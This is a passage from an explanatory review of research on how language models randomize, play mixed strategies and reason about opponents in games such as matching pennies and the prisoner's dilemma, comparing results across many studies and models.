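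The model did far better when Jang and colleagues asked it to state the probabilities for a program to sample from, or to list 20 picks in one reply. The total variation distance from the target was then at most 0.05 in every task. Stating the probabilities was easy because the prompt had already given them. But GPT-4o also estimated how Americans had answered 100 survey questions more accurately when it described the distribution (a distance of 0.22) than when it answered as 100 different people (0.46).

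Training chatbots to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. In three model families, Jang and colleagues compared the instruction-trained version with the original, which only continues text. The average distance from the target was about 0.2 in the original versions and between 0.34 and 0.54 in the instruction-trained ones. They suggest that rewarding single answers teaches a model to repeat the best one.

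Some newer models come closer to the target. GPT-5.4 picked A in 77 percent of calls when the target was 70 percent, though it missed other targets badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still picked A every time. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that 10 of 11 models failed every statistical test when each number came from a separate request.

Foster found the same failure in six recent models that reasoned before answering. The prompt told the model to choose a named letter with a given probability, and Foster tested nine probabilities from 1/100 to 99/100. Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter when the probabilities were unequal. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, whereas following the probabilities exactly would give about 166. A professor who meant to play h = 1/3 but always chose the more likely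 option would never praise a weak student, and would have an expected payoff of 1/3 instead of 5/9.

With equal probabilities, the named letter's share ranged from 51 percent for Gemini to 90 percent for Nemotron 3.5. A share that is too high is worse for the professor than total honesty.

Foster solved the problem by letting the models request a random number between 0 and 1. Nearly all of them did so and compared the number with the target probability. Luna then chose the less likely letter in 178 of 960 replies. Gemma 4 did so in 663 of 3,840, close to the expected 666.

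Models can also randomize without a tool. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string and calculate their choice from it, for example by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking a remainder. When two options had unequal target probabilities, this reduced the divergence from those probabilities by 85 to 98 percent in five models, including GPT-4o. The method works because randomness accumulates over a long string. For example, if each code is odd with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the sum of ten codes is odd with a probability within 0.0001 of 1/2.

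The word "cannot" in the title of Jang and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong. They had also asked GPT-4o to think of a random number and convert it into a choice, but this method relies on a single number being random. In the 70/30 task, the model's numbers ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, all below the 0.7 cutoff, so it always chose A.

### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

A model that can carry out a mixed strategy still has to choose the right one. Foster tested this with a version of matching pennies that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had used with people. Each cell gives Row's prize and then Column's, as multiples of a base amount:

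| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Suppose Column plays Left with probability q. Row expects kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, and these are equal when q = 1/k. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects 2 − p from Left and 1 + p from Right, which are equal when p = 1/2. In equilibrium, each player must leave the other indifferent, so Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left with probability 1/k.

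Raising Row's prize for Top should therefore change Column's behavior but not Row's. Most people would expect the opposite, so the game is a good test of whether a player accounts for its opponent's incentives.

Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8 and the base amount to $10, $100 or $1,000, though no money changed hands. The prompt described a one-time game against another participant and didn't mention randomizing. These are the results for k = 8, with reasoning on:

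| Model | Row plays Top | Same, with random numbers available | Column plays Left | Same, with random numbers available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95% | 55% | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 58% | 23% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 99% | 15% | 9% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99% | 74% | 2% | 9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97% | 53% | 47% | 31% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

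Without the tool, every model chose Top almost every time as Row. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96 percent of people also chose Top. In the replies that Foster read from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku, the models worked out the equilibrium, with a few errors by Haiku, but then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

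Top may be a good choice in a game played once, because it is Row's best response whenever Column plays Left more than one time in eight. Four of the six models played Left more often than that as Column, so Top would have been their best response to a copy of themselves. Gemini and Qwen3.8 would have done badly by playing Top against their own copies. Gemini never played Left as Column, so it would have earned about half as much from Top as from Bottom.

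An opponent that has seen the model play before can exploit predictable choices. Foster used half of the replies to each prompt to find the opponent's best fixed choice, then calculated what that choice would earn against the other half. Without the random-number tool, the opponent earned between 16 and 56 percent more than its equilibrium payoff. With the tool, the gain was indistinguishable from zero against Haiku and Luna and between 4 and 14 percent against the others. Much of the difference between models comes from how often they used the tool, which was optional. At k = 8, Haiku requested a random number in 99 percent of its decisions and Gemma 4 in only 2 percent.

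A higher temperature doesn't replace the tool. It made the open models' immediate answers less predictable, but it moved their choice frequencies towards one half regardless of the equilibrium. When Gemma 4 played Column at k = 8, for example, its share of Left rose from 28 to 32 percent, further from the correct 12.5 percent.

### Independent choices switch at most half of the time

In the matching pennies game, every choice came from a fresh conversation, so the models couldn't react to their own earlier choices. When a player makes several choices in a row, a researcher can look for patterns by counting how often it switches. Suppose the player chooses A with probability p in every round, independently of earlier rounds. It can switch from A to B or from B to A, so the probability of a switch is

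p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)²

The squared term can't be negative, so the rate can't exceed 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only when p is 1/2. An average over many players with different values of p can't exceed 1/2 either. If a large sample has a higher rate, the players' probabilities must be changing from round to round. A low rate doesn't rule out independent choices, since a player who picks A at random 90 percent of the time switches in only 18 percent of rounds.

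Foster also had the models make ten decisions in a row under the same stated probabilities and showed them their earlier choices. When the probabilities were equal, seeing those choices brought five of the six models' shares to between 49 and 55 percent. But these models switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, far above the 50 percent expected from independent choices, which made their next choice easier to predict. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would split evenly in about 12 of 48.

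In 44 of the 48 sequences where the named letter had a probability of 1/3, Gemma 4 chose that letter exactly three times. Independent choices would produce this count in about 12 of the 48. The model apparently used the probability to set a fixed count instead of making each choice independently.

Models do something similar within a single reply. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that the second of two answers seemed to compensate for the first. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models' samples sometimes match the target more closely than random ones would, a sign that the choices aren't independent. The lists of 20 picks that Jang and colleagues collected had nearly correct frequencies, but GPT-4o put the items in almost the same order every time, so an opponent who had seen one list could predict most of the next.

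### Players who alternate every round

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, counted switches in 19,200 pairs of players. They used four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Each pair played one of four games for ten rounds, with six different background stories. In every game, both players choose A or B, and a player's payoff per round is:

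| Game | Both choose A | Only the other chooses B | Only this player chooses B | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmony | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The players saw all earlier actions and payoffs but didn't know how many rounds there would be. In half of the pairs, each player also sent the other a one-sentence cheap-talk message before every round. On average, players switched at 63.8 percent of opportunities without messages and 18.9 percent with them:

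| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% |

The average switching rate of 63.8 percent is above one half, so independent choices can't explain it, but the excess comes from Qwen and Granite. Without messages, 91.5 percent of Qwen players and 83.2 percent of Granite players switched at all nine opportunities. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and story. They increased it in five, all of which involved Falcon or Gemma and a social or team story.

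An average can hide this alternation. If 100 players alternate between A and B every round, and half start with each, exactly 50 percent choose A in every round. Without messages, Qwen chose A in 50.1 percent of its harmony rounds, about what a fair coin would produce, but it switched at 99.8 percent of opportunities.

Lorè and colleagues relate the two figures through the correlation ρ between a player's successive choices:

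switching rate = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

With p = 0.5 and a switching rate of 0.998, ρ is −0.996, close to the lowest possible value of −1. Flips of a fair coin would have a correlation of 0.

In 73 percent of the harmony pairs where both Qwen players alternated perfectly, they switched together, both playing A in one round and B in the next. Simply copying each other's last move wouldn't produce this pattern, because players who started with the same action would repeat it forever, and players who started with different actions would always play opposite ones. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may have avoided repeating the action they had just written, but they didn't test this by varying how the prompt presented earlier rounds.

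### Steady play and good play

In the harmony game, alternating is a mistake because A earns more than B whatever the other player does. Two players who always choose A earn 5 each per round. Two who switch between A and B together each earn 5 in one round and 0 in the next, for an average of 2.5. Qwen's average payoff in this game was 2.37 without messages and 4.68 with them.

Consistent players can still play badly. In the harmony game, two players who always choose B earn nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who always choose B earn 1 each per round, while two who switch together average 2 each. In matching pennies, a player who never switches is the easiest to exploit.

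A higher payoff also doesn't prove that a model has learned to best-respond. Messages raised the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 2.34 to 2.74 because the models chose A more often. In any single round, a player earns more by choosing B, whatever the other player does. Choosing A can still make sense over many rounds if the partner would punish B later, but counting switches can't show whether a model chose A for that reason.

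The lower switching rates may also largely reflect this preference for A. With messages, Qwen stopped alternating and chose A in 90.5 percent of its prisoner's dilemma rounds. Independent choices at that frequency would produce a switching rate of 17 percent, which is not much higher than the actual rate of 13 percent.

The content of the messages explains only part of their effect. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message before each choice. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected switching rate by 13 percentage points compared with no message, and irrelevant sentences about the sky and grass lowered it by 7. For Granite, the latest message made almost no difference, although exchanging messages throughout the game had cut its switching by 73 points. Earlier messages, including the model's own, may have mattered more.

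These results come from small models without long reasoning, at a single temperature and over only ten rounds, so larger models may not alternate in the same way. Neither player has private information in these games, so they can use messages to announce what they intend to do but not to reveal a hidden fact, such as a student's quality.

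## Does a correct choice show reasoning about the other player?

When o3 played the professor in the grading game, it chose h = 0.499, almost exactly the best scheme in theory. The conclusion that o3 reasoned about the employer rests on three claims: that 0.499 was a best response to the employer o3 faced, that o3 found it by working out when the employer gains from hiring, and that it would do the same in a game it had never seen. Payoffs can establish whether the choice was a best response, but not how o3 arrived at it, because other processes would produce the same number.

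### Other routes to the right answer

o3 may have remembered the answer to a well-known example. It may have maximized the payoff formulas in Lin and colleagues' mathematical prompt. The prompt also told it to be rational, so it may have given the answer that economists usually call rational. Or it may have predicted what it would do itself as the employer, which is a good guide when the employer is a copy of the same model.

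Two changes to the game would help to tell these apart. In the first, the employer loses 2 instead of 1 on a weak hire. The professor's payoffs stay the same, but following the grades now earns the employer 1/3 − 4h/3 per student, so it hires only if h is at most 1/4. In the second, the model is told that this employer is irrational and hires every praised student whatever the scheme, which makes h = 1 the professor's best choice.

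| How the model chooses | h if a weak hire costs the employer 2 | h if the employer hires everyone with praise | A further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the example | 1/2 | 1/2 | Fails when the story is unfamiliar |
| Maximizes a formula in the prompt | 1/4, if the formula is updated | 1, if the formula is updated | Fails without the formula |
| Gives the textbook "rational" answer | 1/4 | 1/2 | Changes when the prompt stops asking for rationality |
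| Predicts a copy of itself | 1/4 | 1/2 | Expects the employer to make its own mistakes |
| Works out how this employer will respond | 1/4 | 1 | Chooses in line with its stated beliefs |

The rows can overlap. A model told to be rational may still have to reason about the employer to follow that instruction. A model that predicts what a copy of itself would do is also modelling its opponent, and this method fails only when the opponent differs from it.

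o3 also did well in the abstract and sales versions, which makes it less likely that it simply recognized the professor. But the best scheme was the same in all three versions, so a model that remembered one number could have passed them all.

### Familiar games in disguise

Recall of familiar games explains some correct choices well. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that does well on named textbook games. They gave it random payoff tables, without names or stories, for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Even counting the best of four attempts, it came close to an equilibrium in only 34 percent of games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. Playing every action equally often would have succeeded in 18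 percent of the two-action games. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the model's success rate in two-action games from 34 percent to 10 percent. Formatting may account for some failures, since a larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a usable answer only 8 percent of the time.

A model can also stop making the correct choice when only the description of the game changes. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a player the higher payoff in a single round. Llama-3-8B cooperated in only 2 percent of rounds when the game was named. When the researchers presented the same payoffs as a neutral task, it cooperated in 51 percent of rounds on average. When they also doubled every payoff and added 1, which leaves the incentives unchanged,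 it cooperated in every round. The model had apparently defected at first because it recognized the named game, without comparing the payoffs.

Newer models do much better in unfamiliar games. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, built four games in which memorized answers fail. In one, each player requests between 50 and 70 points and receives them, plus a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent or 8 for requesting exactly 1 less. In the well-known game it is based on, undercutting by 1 is best. Here, the best response to 70 is 68, the best response to 68 is 66, and so on. The prompt described how many of these steps the opponent takes, from none to nine. Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the exact best response in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the game.

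Recall can hardly explain those scores. But both players follow the same payoff rule in all four games, so a model can predict its opponent by repeatedly calculating what it would do itself. The professor and the employer want different things, as do the players in Foster's matching pennies game. In that game, the models playing Row followed their own prize instead of Column's incentives. As Column, most of them correctly chose Left less often when Row's prize multiplier rose from 2 to 4, but they hardly reacted when it rose to 8. The correct intervals in the cheap-talk game may also have come from a formula, since most models accepted an impossible number of intervals.

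### Checking choices against stated beliefs

A researcher can ask a model what it expects the opponent to do and then check whether its choice is a best response to that expectation. This distinguishes a mistaken belief about the opponent from a failure to act on a belief. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides rational play into three abilities: turning a preference into a ranking of outcomes, forming a belief about the opponent, and choosing the best action given both.

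GPT-4, the best model at the time, followed common preferences such as self-interest and equality without error when choosing between two ways to split money. It was much worse at forming beliefs from experience. In rock-paper-scissors, it barely profited from an opponent that simply copied its last move. To test the choice of action, Fan and colleagues used a game with two actions per player, in which one action always paid the opponent more:

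| Before choosing, GPT-4 | Correct predictions | Best responses |
|---|---|---|
| did nothing else | – | 0–10% |
| predicted the opponent's move | 95–100% | 60–75% |
| learned the opponent's move from the prompt | – | 100% |

The ranges cover four sets of payoffs. GPT-4 could predict the opponent's move and could choose the best response to a known move, but it often failed to combine the two. In some runs it ignored its correct prediction, and in others it changed the prediction. Forming a belief first also helped in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023). In that game, the opponent announced a move, and the model had to judge from the payoffs whether the announcement was true. The model found the best response in 50 of 50 cases with this step and 33 of 50 without it.

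In Zhang and Sarkar's games, stated beliefs and actions matched much more closely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the correct number in only 41 to 54 percent of trials but was within one step of it in at least 91 percent. Its written reasoning usually stopped one step too early, and it then best-responded to the resulting belief. If the researchers had scored only its actions, they could have mistaken these errors for an inability to best-respond.

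The scores fell in three of the four games when the models had to infer the opponent's sophistication from 30 of its past moves. The worst results, under 3 percent correct, came from a game in which each player demands between 1 and 20 points. Both get their demands if the total is at most 20. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand gets 80 percent of it and the other gets nothing. For an opponent whose most common demand is 19, the scoring program counts only 18 as correct. But the past moves were generated with noise, and even at the lowest noise level this opponent demands 19 only about 41 percent of the time and usually demands less. Against that mixture, a demand of 18 earns 5.9 points on average and a demand of 15 earns 10.5, so a model that played the best response to the history it saw would have scored zero.

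These tests also included an opponent that ignores the other player. The models correctly identified its likely move but then acted as if the opponent were several steps more sophisticated. We would expect this from a model that gives a clever-looking answer regardless of the opponent, though the noise may explain part of it.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used a program as the opponent, so they knew its beliefs exactly. GPT-5.4 played hide-and-seek with two hiding places, where the seeker wins by picking the same place as the hider. It chose the better place in 36 of 54 decisions, and in 52 of 54 when the researchers also told it how likely the opponent thought it was to pick each place. GPT-5.4 could therefore use the right belief but often failed to infer it, whereas GPT-4 in 2023 often failed to act on beliefs that were correct. The two tests differed in difficulty,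 though, because GPT-4 could read the opponent's best move directly from the payoffs.

Some models seem to have useful information that they neither report nor act on. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical tools to read facts about the opponent, such as its strategy or hidden card, from the internal activity of three open models. These readings were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs in four of five tasks. Acting optimally on them would have raised payoffs in about 95 percent of games. But the tools show only that the network contains the information, not that the model treats it as a belief. The prompt for the repeated games also called for a single letter, so the models had no room to work out a best response in writing.

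### Right choices from wrong beliefs

A model can choose the best action even when it misidentifies its opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play the prisoner's dilemma against five fixed strategies. When the opponent moved at random, the model identified it correctly only 26 percent of the time but gave the best action an average probability of 0.87. Defecting is the best response to any opponent that doesn't react, so the model didn't need to know which such opponent it faced.

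Asking models to predict the other player's choices can raise their payoffs without making the predictions accurate. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated the employee's reactions.

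| Model | Average payoff | Average payoff when asked to predict first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | about chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | better than chance |

Sohail and colleagues attribute the improvement to better reasoning about the opponent, but that can't fully explain it for Gemini and DeepSeek. Groups that switched actions more often also earned more, so the extra step may have helped by making play less repetitive.

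Training can also improve a model's choices without making it good at predicting the other player. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves, and its payoffs improved in both roles against the opponent used in training. But in a separate test, its forecasts of the opponent's moves had a mean squared error of 0.131, still much worse than the 0.052 from always answering 50 percent.

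People can also choose correctly because of a false belief about the other player. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* by Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), 72 students played a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. Students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and more of them picked 0, the equilibrium, against the models. Many of those who picked 0 said they expected the models to reason well. Both models had picked 50, and any number below 50 beats two opponents at 50, so these students won even though their belief was false.

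Barak and Costa-Gomes also combined three checks to identify the students who understood the game. A student had to find the choice that is never worse than any other in a two-player version, best-respond to numbers the researchers revealed, and choose consistently with their own predictions about other students. Only 12 of the 72 students passed all three. A model that failed the same checks would therefore be no worse than most of these students.

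### Changing the opponent

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) gave 28 models the same guessing game and changed only the description of the opponents. For 21 of them, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. These models weren't giving a single memorized answer, but they may have memorized two, because textbooks include both the usual human guesses and the equilibrium of 0. The models had no actual opponents, so we can't tell whether 0 was a best response. GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed 50 under every description, and a few opponents like it could make 0 a losing guess.

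The models also typically guessed 0 when Kim described the opponents as "AI models like you". Predicting a copy doesn't explain this choice, because if every copy guesses the same number, they all tie, whatever the number is.

The copy explanation works better in a public goods game. In *The AI in the Mirror* by Long and Teplica (2025), two players received 10 points per round and could put some into a pool, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each point returns only 0.8 to its contributor, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. But if the partner is certain to contribute the same amount, each point returns 1.6, and a selfish player should contribute everything.

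Long and Teplica told models that their partner was either "another AI agent" or the same model. When both players had selfish instructions, naming the partner as the same model raised contributions by between 2.0 and 3.3 points, according to the table of averages (one sentence in the paper states the opposite). When both had instructions to prioritize collective welfare, it lowered contributions by between 0.4 and 2.8 points. If the models expected a copy to mirror their choices, that could explain the increase under selfish instructions but not the decrease under collective ones. Both effects nearly disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasoning.

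Varying what the opponent actually does is more informative. Sohail and colleagues had GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors against programs with three different depths of reasoning. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each program and did better than the human participants. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), the strongest models also won more often than people did against 15 programs of varying complexity. These results rule out the fixed textbook strategy of playing at random. But a player can beat a predictable program by learning its patterns, without considering the program's goal.

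### What a missed equilibrium means

Failing to play an equilibrium is equally weak evidence that a model is irrational. The model may expect its opponent not to play the equilibrium, as when it guesses 20 against humans. It may work out the equilibrium but not play it, as Gemma 4 did in matching pennies. It may also have a goal other than maximizing its own payoff.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. The models scored similarly in coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Knowing a model's developer helped predict its cooperation more than knowing its size or reasoning ability did. Affonso describes the similar scores as convergence on rational play, but they could also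 reflect similar training texts, since the games are all well known.

The most revealing differences came in the last of ten rounds, when neither player could punish the other any more:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% |

Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it simply didn't apply backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last round to its first. Justifying defection in the early rounds takes backward induction. Defecting in round 10 only requires noticing that the game is ending and that defecting pays more whatever the other player does. A preference for cooperation is therefore plausible, especially since the example prompt gives the payoffs without telling the model to maximize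 them. A good test would be to add that instruction. If a model then defected in round 10, this would show that it had been able to find the selfish choice without the instruction.

The cooperation that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found in three larger models is harder to explain as a preference. Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round when they answered without reasoning, although the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. When the researchers renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 percent. A preference for a higher payoff to the other player would have favored cooperation just as much under the new names. Affonso's prompts used arbitrary letters for the actions, so the word "cooperate" can't have triggered Claude's behavior there.

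Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the networks' internal activity. In Llama-3-8B, the layers up to about three quarters of the way through favored "Defect", later layers shifted strongly towards "Cooperate", and the final layer partly reversed that shift. They could move the probability of cooperation anywhere from 0 to 0.925 by adjusting the network's internal activity along one direction. They conclude that the models are capable of equilibrium play, but that a circuit triggered by certain words suppresses it.

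The adjustment is good evidence that this direction influences the choice, but the evidence for hidden competence is much weaker. The layer-by-layer readings came from prompts showing a history in which both players had always defected, so the early lean towards "Defect" may only continue that pattern. In 48 random games with neutral labels, where the words couldn't trigger the circuit, play came close to an equilibrium in 42 percent of games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17 percent for Qwen2.5-32B, 8 percent for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B. Llama-3-70B also had the strongest lean towards cooperation, yet by the researchers' own distance measure it almost always defected after reasoning. This conflicts with their report that the networks' final lean matches how the models play when they reason first.

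### Written reasoning as evidence

In o3's log, the obedience condition comes first and h = 0.499 follows from it. There is a good case for taking such a derivation seriously, since a language model generates each word from the words before it and a written calculation can therefore directly affect the answer.

Das and Dube found signs that a correct choice does reflect reasoning about the other player. They paused the model's reasoning after every sentence and measured its belief about which opponent it faced and which action it favored. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the belief typically settled 40 percent of the way through the reasoning, and the action only at 98 percent. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in action better than changes in action predicted later changes in belief. Deleting a single sentence, such as one about the opponent's cooperation in almost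 every round, changed the model's predictions for later sentences.

Zhang and Sarkar found that models chose correctly more often when they wrote about what the opponent expected of them. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to judge the opponent from past moves, it chose correctly 21 percent of the time with such a statement and 10 percent without. The reasoning may have helped, or the models may have written such statements more often in easier trials.

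A correct derivation doesn't rule out recall, because a model that has learned the answer to the grading game has probably learned the derivation too. The written reasoning can also leave things out. In one of Das and Dube's games, the idea of exploiting the opponent appeared in the model's internal activity about 600 tokens before the word "exploit" appeared in its reasoning. More reasoning doesn't always improve a belief, either. In 95 percent of the cases where the model finished a round with the wrong idea about an opponent that copied its moves, it had held the right one earlier.

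Researchers also have to decide what counts as reasoning about an opponent. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), two AI models classified written explanations by whether the text contained reasoning about the opponent, and disagreed in hundreds of cases. Gemini counted only explicit hypotheses about the opponent's strategy or type, while the other model used a different threshold.

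Changing a belief in a model's text and checking whether its choice changes is a stronger test than reading the text. GPT-5.4 passed a version of this test when it chose much better after Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true belief. A smaller model that they had trained by reinforcement learning did not clearly pass. When they replaced the true beliefs in its text with shuffled ones, some of its actions changed, but its forecasts stayed about as accurate.
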